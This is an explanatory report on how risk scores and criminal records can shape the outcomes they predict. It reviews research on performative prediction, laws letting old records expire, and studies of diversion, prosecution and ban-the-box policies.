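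Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. Doctors either still treat everyone as they did before or have changed the treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. The proof covers a simple setting in which the hospital treated either everybody or nobody before it introduced the model.

A prediction can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts. A rain forecast stays calibrated after publication and is still a good reason to carry an umbrella. An employer who only wants a forecast can use a score in the same way. But a probation service wants to change the outcome, so if a score stays perfectly calibrated after officers start to act on it, that is a sign that their actions aren't working.

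*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a real model that raises similar concerns. The model was meant to find pneumonia patients whom hospitals could safely treat at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. Sending them home because of that score would have taken away the care that probably kept their risk low. A parole board could make the same mistake if it dropped close supervision for a man because of a low risk score based on data about men under close supervision.

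Van Geloven and colleagues recommend "prediction under interventions", which means estimating a patient's risk separately for each available treatment. A parole board or an employer could likewise ask, for example, for the man's risk if he gets the warehouse job and if he doesn't.

Such estimates require more than changing one of a model's inputs. A New Zealand heart-disease model gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication a five-year risk of 15%, which falls to 11% if a doctor changes the entry to "no medication". The medication almost certainly isn't harming her. People who take it tend to have been less healthy before they started, in ways the model doesn't record. For the same reason, changing the employment entry in a tool that predicts reoffending can't show how getting a job would affect this applicant's risk.

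### Who can steer

Not every forecaster can change what happens. If one small employer in a large city rejects the warehouse applicant because of his score, he can apply somewhere else. If every employer buys the same score, he can't escape it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this difference, which they and others call performative power:

P = the maximum, over the actions a that a firm could take, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))]

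Here z(u) is a person's current data, zₐ(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action a, and "dist" is the investigator's chosen measure of difference. If P is zero, the firm can only learn about people, but the more power it has, the more it may gain by steering them.

In a simple economic model of the idea, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because people can switch freely between them. This suggests that for job applicants, who aren't the customers of background-check companies and can't switch between them, the number of companies matters less than whether they can find an employer who doesn't use the checks.

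Investigators can put a lower limit on a firm's power without knowing everything it could do, because the effect of any one action is enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a rough calculation for Google's power over visits to a price-comparison site. In an experiment, moving a result down the page cut the traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. They reduce that by a fifth to allow for sites in second place, and suppose that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google and that 70% of those visits happen while the site is in the top two. Multiplying gives

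0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

so Google could influence about 30% of the traffic. The figure concerns clicks, which are easy to move. Whether recommendations also change what people like is a separate question (a later section takes it up), and nobody has produced a comparable figure for reoffending scores in the work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey.

### Whether anyone can know what a score does

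A critic might accept the mathematics and still reject the view, because the formula R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f is invented and no parole board knows how its own predictions affect reoffending. Each person receives one score, so nobody sees what that person would have done with a different one. A wrong guess could lead to more victims. If a board announces 20% because it believes in a self-fulfilling effect, but the risk is 60% whatever it announces, 40 more people in every 100 will reoffend than it expected.

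Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show how hard it is to estimate a prediction's effect on the outcome. They propose training a second model to predict the outcome from both a person's features and the old score. But a score is normally a fixed function of the features. If everyone with the same record received the same score of 40%, researchers can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of the score using the data alone.

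They prove that the effect can be recovered in three situations:

- The scores contain some randomness, so that people with the same record receive different ones.
- The scoring model is much more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes, so its scores vary in ways that the underlying risk does not.
- The scores come in steps, such as "medium" and "high", while the underlying risk changes smoothly.

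The steps are probably the most useful for criminal justice. People just below and just above a cut-off have nearly the same records but different labels, so a sudden jump in reoffending at the cut-off suggests that the label caused it. All three methods require someone to have stored the score along with the record and the outcome. They also assume that a person's score affects only that person, which is false if rejecting one applicant gives the job to another.

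Randomised trials give firmer answers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients do. Boards or probation offices could do the same. Fybish and Susnjak note that withholding a recommended intervention from some patients to gather data raises ethical problems. Those problems are smaller before anyone knows whether the tool helps, which is a reason to run the trial before the tool is in general use. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that if modellers know enough about how people respond to build a good simulation, they can do much of the retraining in the simulation, without trying each version on real people.

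Not knowing how a prediction affects people is also no reason to judge it by accuracy instead. A board that ignores the effect of its scores in practice assumes the effect is zero, and it has no more evidence for zero than for any other number. Measuring the effect in courts and schools requires field studies, which this report discusses later. For tools that haven't yet been studied this way, Fybish and Susnjak suggest sorting uses of prediction by how strongly they are likely to affect outcomes and how much is at stake, and monitoring most closely those where both are high.

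### Who decides which outcome is good

If accuracy doesn't determine which outcome to aim for, a person or an institution must choose. Most people would agree that less reoffending is better, but they would disagree about how many innocent applicants an employer may turn away to avoid one theft, or how much extra supervision a parolee should put up with for a small drop in his risk. A company that sells scores might settle such questions in favour of its customers, and a platform might steer people towards whatever is most profitable.

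Those who judge predictions by their effects can answer that someone already makes this choice. In the example with a cut-off at 50%, a board that announces 60% and calls itself neutral brings about the outcome with three times as much reoffending. The choice is only harder to see, because it depends on where retraining happened to start.

The technical work can also be separated from the choice of values. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research by Michael Kim and Perdomo on models of how outcomes respond to predictions. Under certain conditions, one such model is enough to find the best predictions for any loss function in a broad class. Statisticians could then estimate the responses, and a legislature or a court could decide how to weigh crimes against lost jobs without needing a new model each time it changed the weighting. The method needs data from randomised predictions, so it doesn't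 avoid the difficulties of estimation.

### Whether it is honest to choose a forecast for its effects

The charge of dishonesty is harder to answer. In the example with R(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f, a score of 0% has the lowest error and leads to the least crime. But if the board announced that score, it would be telling employers that none of these men will reoffend, when it knows that one in five will. Employers and anyone the men later robbed could fairly complain that the board had manipulated them.

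A forecaster might give a false forecast to reduce error, as well as out of kindness. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups, one likely and one unlikely to have an outcome, in which the model with the lowest error exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose the rates would be 70% and 30% if everyone received a score of 50%, and each extra ten points of score adds two points of risk. The accurate, stable score for the high-risk group is 75%, because 75% of the group would then have the outcome. A score of about 83% has the lowest error, although only about 77% of the group would then have the outcome. The higher score raises their risk, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

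Fybish and Susnjak summarise a dilemma from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. People who want to use the influence of predictions for good risk letting their values undermine the credibility of their models, while those who want to cancel that influence give up benefits it could bring. Credibility also matters in practice, because a false score of 0% works only as long as employers believe it. Once they learn that the board chooses scores for their effects, they will stop relying on them and will no longer respond as the board intended.

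A board has several options that don't require a false statement. If either of two scores would prove accurate once announced, as 20% and 60% would in the cut-off example, a board that announces 20% is telling the truth and can openly explain why it prefers that score. A board can also publish a conditional forecast, such as 20% for a man who finds work and 40% for one who doesn't. That forecast stays correct whatever the employer decides, and it shows the employer what depends on the decision. Or the board can keep the forecast "private", in Grunberg and Modigliani's term, and show it only to the people who arrange the man's supervision and support.

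Changing how people respond to a score may be better than changing the score. The 40% forecast in the first example comes true only because employers act on it. If a law stopped employers from seeing the score, and nothing else linked it to the man's conduct, his risk would be 20% whatever score the board gave him, so 20% would be the accurate score.

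## The view that the record of the past should expire

People who think the record should expire want a parolee's convictions to stop counting after a time. They would want this even if the convictions still improved a forecast and nobody could show that using them made anyone behave worse. A law that only hides his score from employers leaves the convictions on file, where anyone who finds them can draw their own conclusions.

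The reset principle also lets an old conviction count for less over time, but only as fast as the risk falls. An expiry rule goes further, which makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose a tenth of a bank's loan applicants have an old, settled default and a 12% chance of defaulting again, while the others have a 4% chance. If the bank can't see old defaults, its best forecast for everyone is 4.8%, and its average squared error rises by only about 1%. The estimated risk falls by more than half for applicants with an old default and rises by a fifth for everyone else, so the dispute is less about how much accuracy a society loses than about who should bear the loss.

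### Reasons to forget something that still predicts

The best-known case for expiry is *Delete* (2009), by the information-policy scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. In a passage quoted by the review journal Jotwell, he writes that for most of history "forgetting has been the norm and remembering the exception." Cheap storage and easy search have reversed this. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom US border officials turned away in 2006. A guard had looked him up online and found an accurate article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, about forty years before the search.

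Mayer-Schönberger proposed expiry dates for files. In a talk quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, he explains that software would ask people how long they want to keep each file they save, and would delete it on that date unless they changed their minds. He hoped the question would make people think about how long information should last. Parsons, in a review of *Delete*, accepts that we need to delete more but calls the plan to build forgetting into all file formats and operating systems "absolutely devastatingly incorrect". The plan also might not help the warehouse applicant, because the person who saves the information picks the date, and a court or a background-check company has little reason to pick an early one.

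*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies the argument to AI systems that keep a history of their users. When two people know each other for years, both forget most of what they said and did. Neither can bring up every old quarrel, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system and the company behind it can keep the whole history, while the user remembers only fragments. In a dispute over a refused loan, for example, the company can quote old conversations and the customer has no record of their own to answer with. Dorri and Zwick think this imbalance matters even if the company never abuses it, because people who expect a permanent record may censor themselves.

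The paper hypothesizes that a moderate amount of memory in AI systems improves people's well-being and that years of memory across many parts of life reduces it, so it doesn't propose that systems forget everything. The paper is conceptual and has no data to test this. The comparison with human memory has limits. People forget awkward remarks, but a man who was robbed at knifepoint probably remembers it, and courts kept registers of convictions long before computers. Mutual forgetting is therefore a better argument for letting records of small matters expire than for doing the same with serious ones.

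In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt (2019) makes an argument that doesn't depend on how people forget. She starts from the idea that we form our sense of who we are partly by seeing ourselves as others see us and partly by resisting what we see. She argues that software can turn any set of data about a person's conduct into several different descriptions. The warehouse applicant, for example, can be described by his burglary arrest or by his twelve quiet years. Having to find his way among such descriptions is part of what makes him an agent. If every system around him acts on the same description, he has less room to do so, and Hildebrandt points out that this happens whether or not the description is correct.

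Hildebrandt adds that nobody can train an algorithm on future data, so no system's description of a man can include what he does next. The same is true of weather forecasts, and a forecaster can allow for it by giving a probability. Her point about many systems sharing one description is harder to answer, but it doesn't lead directly to deletion. She wants the people a system affects to take part in its design and to be able to contest its results, and a man who wants to offer a different description of himself may need more data on file. Her argument supports expiry mainly where one old fact outweighs everything else in the record.

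### What the law allows to lapse

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, covers companies that sell credit and background reports. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars them from reporting:

- bankruptcies more than ten years old;
- arrests, civil suits and civil judgments more than seven years old, or older than the statute of limitations if that is longer;
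- debts that went to collection more than seven years ago;
- any other adverse item more than seven years old, except a criminal conviction.

Background-check companies once had to stop reporting convictions as well, seven years after the case ended or the person left prison or went on parole. Congress removed that limit in 1998, so a company can now report a forty-year-old conviction without breaking this law.

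The warehouse applicant's only record is an arrest from twelve years ago, so the company that checks him should leave it out of its report. The time limits don't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 a year or more, or to loans and life insurance of $150,000 or more. Congress set these amounts in 1996 and the provision doesn't adjust them for inflation, so the exemption covers more jobs as wages rise, and could already cover a supervisor's. The limits also bind only the companies that sell reports, so they don't stop an employer from searching court records directly.

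State "clean slate" laws automatically seal some convictions, without requiring anyone to apply. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018. In Michigan, automatic sealing began in 2023 and covers many misdemeanours after seven years and some felonies after ten, but not the most serious crimes. Police and courts can usually still see a sealed record.

The right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is not tied to a fixed number of years. People can make an organisation delete their data if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists broad exceptions for free expression, legal obligations, official tasks, public health, research and archives, and legal claims. The exception for official tasks makes the right more useful against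 private companies than against public bodies. A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, covers police files on crime.

An important test of this view involved SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies banks with credit information. When a German court discharges someone's remaining debts after insolvency, the public register shows the discharge for six months, but SCHUFA kept its record for three years. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, held that private agencies may not keep the information longer than the public register does. It reasoned that a discharge is meant to let people re-enter economic life, and that lenders were still counting the discharge against them. After six months, the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and the agency must delete the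 entry.

In the companion case, the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle. The judgment limits how lenders may use a score but doesn't set an age at which a fact expires.

German courts then had to decide which records the six-month rule covered. A man had paid three debts late, one of them by 21 months, and SCHUFA kept telling companies that his risk of default was "very critical". A Cologne appeal court awarded him €500, reasoning that SCHUFA should have deleted the entries once he had paid. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the award in December 2025, according to heise online's *Credit data storage*. His creditors had reported the debts directly to SCHUFA, so keeping the entries did not undermine the time limit of any public register.

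The judges instead approved of a code of conduct that allows agencies to keep settled debts on record for three years. The period is 18 months if the person had only one debt, paid it within 100 days and has nothing else on file, and it can be even shorter in special circumstances. SCHUFA argues that without such data, lenders would make fewer loans and charge more interest, which is the harm to other borrowers in the bank example.

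In OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 05.08.2025* (2025), the Munich appeal court found that a settled default still significantly raises the risk of another one three years later. Under the code's three-year limit, the entry lapses at that point anyway. This is expiry in the strict sense, where a useful fact is dropped because somebody has decided that it has counted against the person for long enough.

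Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Recital 42 explains that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". It lists nationality, debts, number of children and type of car among the characteristics that can't support such a judgment on their own.

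The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. Such systems count as high-risk and must meet separate requirements, including human oversight. The ban mainly concerns law enforcement and those who act for it, so it would rarely apply to a warehouse employer.

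The ban also does not make any fact expire. A conviction is actual behaviour, however old it is, and the Act sets no date after which a probation service must ignore it. The Dutch probation service used a reoffending tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. Updating can fix faults of this kind, but someone who wants old convictions to lapse would still object to a corrected version that used them.

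### Whether employers guess when they cannot see

Critics of expiry argue that employers who can't see records will guess who has one. Suppose 30 of 100 men in one group have a record, compared with 10 of 100 in another. An employer who can see the records can treat the 70 men without one in the first group the same as the 90 in the second. But if the records are hidden, an employer who still wants to avoid hiring men with records may prefer everyone in the second group. The rule then harms the 70 men in the first group who have no record. Economists call this statistical discrimination.

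"Ban the box" laws made it possible to test the argument. They remove the box asking about criminal records from job application forms, so employers must wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there. They varied whether the applicant had a criminal record and whether he had a typically white or typically black name.

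Before the ban-the-box laws, employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant who had none, so applicants with records had good reason to want the question removed. But at the companies that removed it, white applicants went from receiving 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants to receiving 43% more. (Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Study Finds Employer Bias Increased After 'Ban-the-Box'* gives 45%, the figure in an earlier version of the study.) The design is strong because the applicants differed only in what the researchers changed, though the study measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, not who was hired.

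In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen compared actual employment in places that adopted such laws at different times. Employment fell by 5.1% among young black men without a college degree, and the effect grew over time, according to a summary by EconoFact. Employment rose among older black men with little education and among highly educated black women, as Kreuze reports. One would expect this pattern if employers were using age, race and schooling to guess who had a recent record.

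EconoFact describes similar results for other kinds of information. When laws stopped employers from checking credit histories, black job-seekers became 7–16% less likely to find work. When employers were allowed to test for drugs, employment of low-skilled black men rose by 7–30%.

The employment result has not held up in every survey. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) found that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded some of the laws. After they corrected the coding, they still found much the same loss of jobs in the Current Population Survey, but no detectable effect in the far larger American Community Survey. The two results differ by more than chance would explain, so at least one survey is misleading, and Burton and Wasser conclude that the finding isn't robust.

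Other researchers have found gains. In *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods* (2021), Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger estimated that the laws raised employment among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%. In related work, they found that employers began to ask for more education and experience instead, and that black men gained while women, especially black women, lost. Terry-Ann Craigie found that people with convictions became about 30% more likely to hold public-sector jobs, which most of these laws cover. But Evan Rose found that a Seattle law that also covered private employers had almost no effect on the employment or earnings of people with records.

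The evidence that employers guess is therefore fairly good at the callback stage, where Agan and Starr observed it directly, and mixed for jobs. Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, argues that even if the social science is correct, the objection misplaces the blame. US law already forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, so one could enforce that law instead of giving up on ban-the-box laws. This is a fair answer about who is at fault, but unless enforcement improves, it doesn't help a young black man without a record whose application nobody answers.

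Employers may also have less reason to guess about applicants' records under an expiry rule than under ban-the-box. A ban-the-box law hides all records at the first stage of hiring, however recent, while a seven-year limit hides only those older than seven years. An employer who sees a clean report under that limit knows that the applicant has no reported conviction from the past seven years. That is most of what the employer wanted to know, so the employer has less to infer from the applicant's race than with a blank form. None of the studies above tested this difference.

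### What happened to people whose records were sealed

Sonja Starr, a co-author of the callback experiment, and J. J. Prescott, another legal scholar, obtained data on sealed convictions in Michigan from before sealing became automatic. People then had to wait at least five years and apply to a judge. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020) reports that only 6.5% of those who qualified got their records sealed within five years of becoming eligible. Within a year of sealing, the wages of people whose records were sealed were over 22% higher than their earlier path would have predicted, mostly because people without jobs found work and people with very little work found more. Their later crime rates were low and compared well with the general population's.

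People who apply to a judge to have a record sealed are likely to be unusually organised, and may apply just when they are about to look for a better job, so their wages might have risen without the sealing. The low crime rates could also mean that the people who apply are low-risk, in which case the rates don't show what would happen if a state sealed everybody's record.

*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (2024), by Amanda Agan, Andrew Garin and colleagues, separated these explanations by linking felony cases in San Joaquin County, California, to tax records. A 2014 ballot measure, Proposition 47, allowed the state to reduce some old felonies to misdemeanours, and the county's agencies worked through the cases in a nearly random order. People who had probably asked for the reduction did better afterwards, but the larger group whose records the county changed without being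 asked did not. The study didn't test sealing itself, because a reduction leaves a misdemeanour on the record.

The same team examined laws that remove records altogether in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), and again found no improvement in employment on average. The exception was work through gig platforms, which often run a background check but don't interview applicants. The researchers suggest that a record does most of its harm by keeping people out of jobs early in their careers, and that sealing it years later doesn't give them the experience they missed.

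These results weaken the claim that sealing old records puts people back to work. They count less against expiry itself, because Mayer-Schönberger and Hildebrandt don't base their argument on wages. If records do their damage early, the results may support shorter waiting periods. But shorter waiting periods would hide more predictive records, so employers would lose more useful information and have a stronger reason to guess what is hidden.

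### Cut-offs, discounting and deletion

A rule-maker can let a record expire in several ways, and the choice affects people differently depending on when they changed. Suppose three men were each convicted at 20. The first never offends again. The second is convicted again at 24 and then stops offending. The third is convicted again at 24 and at 32.

Under a seven-year cut-off, each conviction counts as 1 for seven years and then as 0. Under gradual discounting, its weight starts at 1 and halves every four years. Under full deletion, the state in this example wipes everyone's record at 28. The table shows the total weight of each man's record at 28 and at 36.

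| | Cut-off | Discounting | Deletion at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed early | 0, then 0 | 0.25, then 0.06 | 0, then 0 |
| Changed late | 1, then 0 | 0.75, then 0.19 | 0, then 0 |
| Did not change | 1, then 1 | 0.75, then 0.69 | 0, then 1 |

The man who changed early does well by 28 under every rule, but he fares badly under the cut-off before then. At 26 he has been clean for six years, yet his conviction still counts in full under the cut-off, while discounting has already reduced its weight to about 0.35. However, discounting never reduces the weight to zero, so an employer who rejects anybody with a weight above zero would reject him for life.

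At 28, the man who changed late and the third man, who didn't change, have identical records, so no rule can treat them differently. Deletion frees both on the same day, sooner than the other rules would. Anyone who hires the third man between 28 and 32 will then see nothing of his past, whereas the cut-off hides it only from 31 to 32. Clean slate laws usually reduce this risk by requiring a period without a new conviction before they seal an old one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no such condition, so an arrest lapses after seven years even if the person has had several more since.

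Discounting is also the easiest rule to fit to evidence, since a statistician can choose the rate at which the weight falls. If it falls exactly as fast as the measured risk, the result is the same as counting clean years, and nobody has forgotten anything that still predicts. It becomes expiry only when someone sets the rate faster than the data support. Dorri and Zwick suggest combining the methods for AI systems. Old records would lose weight, the user could declare an amnesty for a chosen period, and a company would need fresh consent before it used old data for a high-risk purpose. (Later sections look at how such controls work on recommenders and assistants.)

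Deletion, unlike the other two rules, destroys information that could help the person or others like him. A man who changed late may want to show how far he has come, and he needs the old record to do it. Researchers also need old records to learn how quickly risk falls, and the New York estimates of clean time were already less certain because the files left out people with sealed arrests. A state can hide a record from employers and still keep it for research. Michigan did so, which let Prescott and Starr study sealed convictions using data without names.

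## Whether records and scores cause the behaviour they predict

In the parole example, every ten points of score added five points of risk, but those numbers were only an illustration. If real scores barely affect what people do, judging them by their effects will seldom lead to a different verdict from judging them by their accuracy. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from studies of criminal records, the main input to most risk scores.

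### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a court convicts 1,000 defendants and lets off another 1,000, and 300 of the first group reoffend compared with 200 of the second. The convictions may have caused the difference. But if judges let off the people who seemed least likely to reoffend, there would be a gap even if a conviction changed nobody's behaviour. The comparison can also make leniency look less effective than it is, if judges take pity on young defendants, who reoffend more often.

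A large study from Florida has this problem. Judges there can withhold a formal conviction when they sentence someone guilty of a felony to probation. That person keeps their civil rights and may lawfully tell an employer that they have no felony conviction. *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) compared 95,919 men and women sentenced between 2000 and 2002. Those with the formal conviction were significantly more likely to be convicted of another felony within two years. The difference was larger among women, white people and those who had reached 30 without a conviction.

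The researchers adjusted for characteristics of the offenders and their counties. But the judges chose whom to spare, and they may have noticed things in court, such as remorse or a supportive family, that databases don't record. A better test would compare similar defendants who were treated differently for reasons unrelated to them.

### Defendants who avoided a conviction in Texas

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, found two such cases in Harris County, Texas. Diversion here means letting a defendant avoid a conviction, usually by admitting guilt and completing probation, after which the judge dismisses the case.

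In September 1994, a new law made diversion less attractive to prosecutors in minor drug and property felonies, because they could no longer threaten prison for people who broke the agreement. The diversion rate for these cases fell by 24 percentage points. In November 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a plan for a bigger jail, and the courts responded by diverting more people. The rate for low-risk, first-time felony defendants rose by 18 percentage points. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel compared defendants just before each change with those just after it.

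Diversion reduced the share of people with a new conviction within ten years by close to half, or about 30 percentage points in the first case and 26 in the second. The total number of new convictions fell by about 75%. One change made diversion more common and the other made it less common, so a general trend in crime can't easily explain both results. In 1994, the affected defendants mostly served probation either way, so they differed mainly in whether they were convicted.

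Employment also rose, by 18 percentage points in the 1994 group. The estimate for the 2007 group was similar but too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The gains were larger in industries that employ few people with felony convictions, such as retail and health care, which suggests that diversion worked partly by keeping those jobs open to defendants.

Another explanation is that people on diversion had an extra reason to behave, since a new offence could bring back the original charge. But completed agreements lasted under three years on average, and in the 1994 group the benefits were still growing after twenty years. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel think this threat is unlikely to explain everything, though they can't rule it out.

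They also estimated each defendant's risk from age, sex, race and earlier misdemeanours, and found that diversion helped the highest-risk defendants most. It halved the gap in reconvictions between people near the top of the risk ranking and people in the middle. A court that used such a score to reserve diversion for the lowest-risk defendants would therefore withhold it from the people who benefit most.

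### Misdemeanours that prosecutors dropped

Researchers can also use differences between prosecutors. Suppose a strict prosecutor drops 20 of every 100 cases and a lenient one drops 30. Within two years, 40 of the strict prosecutor's defendants face a new charge, compared with 37 of the lenient one's. If chance decided who got which prosecutor, the ten extra dropped cases explain the three fewer people with new charges:

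effect of dropping a case = (37 − 40) ÷ (30 − 20) = −0.3

Dropping a case thus lowers the chance of a new charge by 30 percentage points for the defendants the two prosecutors would treat differently. The calculation assumes that prosecutors affect defendants only through this decision, and that the lenient prosecutor would drop every case the strict one would.

*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) applied this method to 67,060 nonviolent misdemeanour cases in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Prosecutors there take turns in the courtrooms where cases begin, so cases are assigned to them almost at random. Dropping a case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, a 53% reduction. The effect appeared within three months and lasted for at least six years.

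A simple comparison of dropped and prosecuted cases, with the usual statistical adjustments, showed a reduction of only ten points. Agan and colleagues suspect that prosecutors often spare people who seem less to blame but are more likely to return, such as those with addictions. The data confirm this for young defendants. The simple comparison understated the effect of prosecution here, while in Florida it would probably overstate the effect of a conviction.

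For defendants without an earlier record, the reduction was 81%. For those who already had one, the estimates were imprecise and even pointed towards more complaints. Agan and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the new record causes the harm, because months of court dates would disrupt the lives of both groups. Nearly three quarters of prosecuted cases ended without a conviction, but in Massachusetts a formal charge alone creates a state record that some employers can obtain. The warehouse applicant also has a charge without a conviction, although burglary is more serious than the offences in this study.

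The outcome measured was a new complaint, so the effect might partly reflect police treating people with records more harshly. However, the effect was larger for offences where police have less discretion over arrests, which suggests that defendants' behaviour changed too.

The results apply directly only to the roughly 10% of defendants whose cases could have gone either way. The prosecutor's name was also missing from the files in 67% of otherwise suitable cases, but the estimate barely changed when the researchers filled in many of the missing names from the pattern of who was working in each court. When a new district attorney made dropping such cases the default, defendants also had fewer new complaints over the following year, and reported crime did not appear to rise.

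### How employers respond to a record

A criminal record could lead to crime by costing people jobs. In 2001, the sociologist Devah Pager tested how employers respond to a record. She sent two pairs of young men, one white and one black, to apply for entry-level jobs with a total of 350 employers in Milwaukee. One man in each pair claimed to have a felony drug conviction and to have served 18 months in prison. The two swapped roles every week so that differences in charm or appearance would cancel out.

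Employers were one-half to one-third as likely to consider the man with the record, according to UW–Madison, where Pager worked. The white men received callbacks for 17% of applications with a record and 34% of those without. For the black men, the figures were 5% and 14%. Wisconsin already restricted employers' use of criminal records, so the penalty may have been larger elsewhere.

A newer survey experiment with 1,080 employers, *The mark or trace of a criminal record* (Lageson and Apel, 2025), found a large penalty for a record in a background-check report and a smaller one for a record that turned up in an internet search. The penalty for the official record was larger for white applicants than for black ones. The paper's review of earlier experiments found that the racial gap in the penalty had narrowed over 20 years. In a survey of 806 hiring professionals in *Can you Erase the Mark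 of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2025), 68% said their organisation did background checks.

These experiments show that having a record makes people less likely to get interviews. They can't show that getting fewer interviews leads to crime, because the applicants were actors or existed only on paper.

### Where a new record makes no clear difference

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found no benefit from diversion among people who already had a felony record. Together with the Massachusetts results, this suggests that a first record does much more harm than a later one. That difference would also fit the finding that removing a record years later doesn't raise employment on average. The parole applicant with the 60% score already has convictions, so he differs from the people who provide the best evidence for a self-fulfilling effect.

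Penalties don't always make people more likely to reoffend. Agan and colleagues cite studies in which tougher penalties for traffic offences and drink-driving reduced repeat offences. Some studies of prison find that it increases later crime, while others find that it reduces it.

### From records to scores

None of these studies varied a risk score. Employers can look up a conviction, and it can cost someone a professional licence. A score is usually a number that a judge or a parole officer sees, and the person may never learn it. It can then affect his behaviour only by changing somebody's decision:

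effect of the score = its effect on the decision × the decision's effect on behaviour

Suppose a high score made prosecutors ten percentage points more likely to pursue a borderline case. If prosecution raises the chance of a new complaint by 29 points, as in Massachusetts, the score raises that chance by 0.10 × 29, or about three points. So even if records cause a lot of harm, a score that changes few decisions may cause little.

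Scores only sometimes change decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools before trial, and cites studies in which such tools made judges more lenient. It also describes an experiment in which employment offices gave randomly chosen caseworkers software that recommended a programme for each job-seeker, and the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

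The most direct test so far is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the score for some arrested people but not others. In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported preliminary results from fewer than 2,000 cases. Showing judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people did next.

Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) used differences between bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami to estimate the effects of detention before trial. Detention made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job later. It had no net effect on future crime. A high score that leads to detention can therefore raise a person's next score by making a conviction more likely, even if they commit no more crime than they otherwise would have.

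### How one score can feed the next

Laufer, in *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Risk Assessments*, simulates what could happen over many such rounds. In his model, a high-risk classification leads to stricter treatment, such as a curfew that makes it harder to work, and so makes another high-risk classification more likely. If pᵢ is the chance of a high-risk classification at assessment i, and Xᵢ₋₁ is 1 if the previous result was high-risk and 0 if it wasn't, then

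pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)

Everyone starts at 50%. One high-risk result raises the chance to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%. If the first result is low-risk, the chance falls to 33%. Each new result counts for less as the person's history grows.

The process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with one more of the same colour. Laufer varies how much is added, to represent how strongly each decision affects a person's life. Everyone starts out identical, with a 50% chance of a high-risk result. With a tenth of a ball added each time, one high-risk result raises the chance of another to only 52%, and in the long run more than nine people in ten settle between 30% and 70%. With ten balls added, one high-risk result raises the chance to 92%, and about four in five people end up below 10%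 or above 90%.

A standard validation study wouldn't reveal this. It usually scores people once and checks for arrests over a year or two. By then, the tool may correctly separate people whose risks differ because of earlier decisions. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because an urn of this type produces exactly the same patterns as a population in which each person has their own fixed risk. Gottfredson and Hirschi could explain those patterns by lasting differences in self-control. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need something that changes a decision for reasons unrelated to the person, as the ballot did in Texas.

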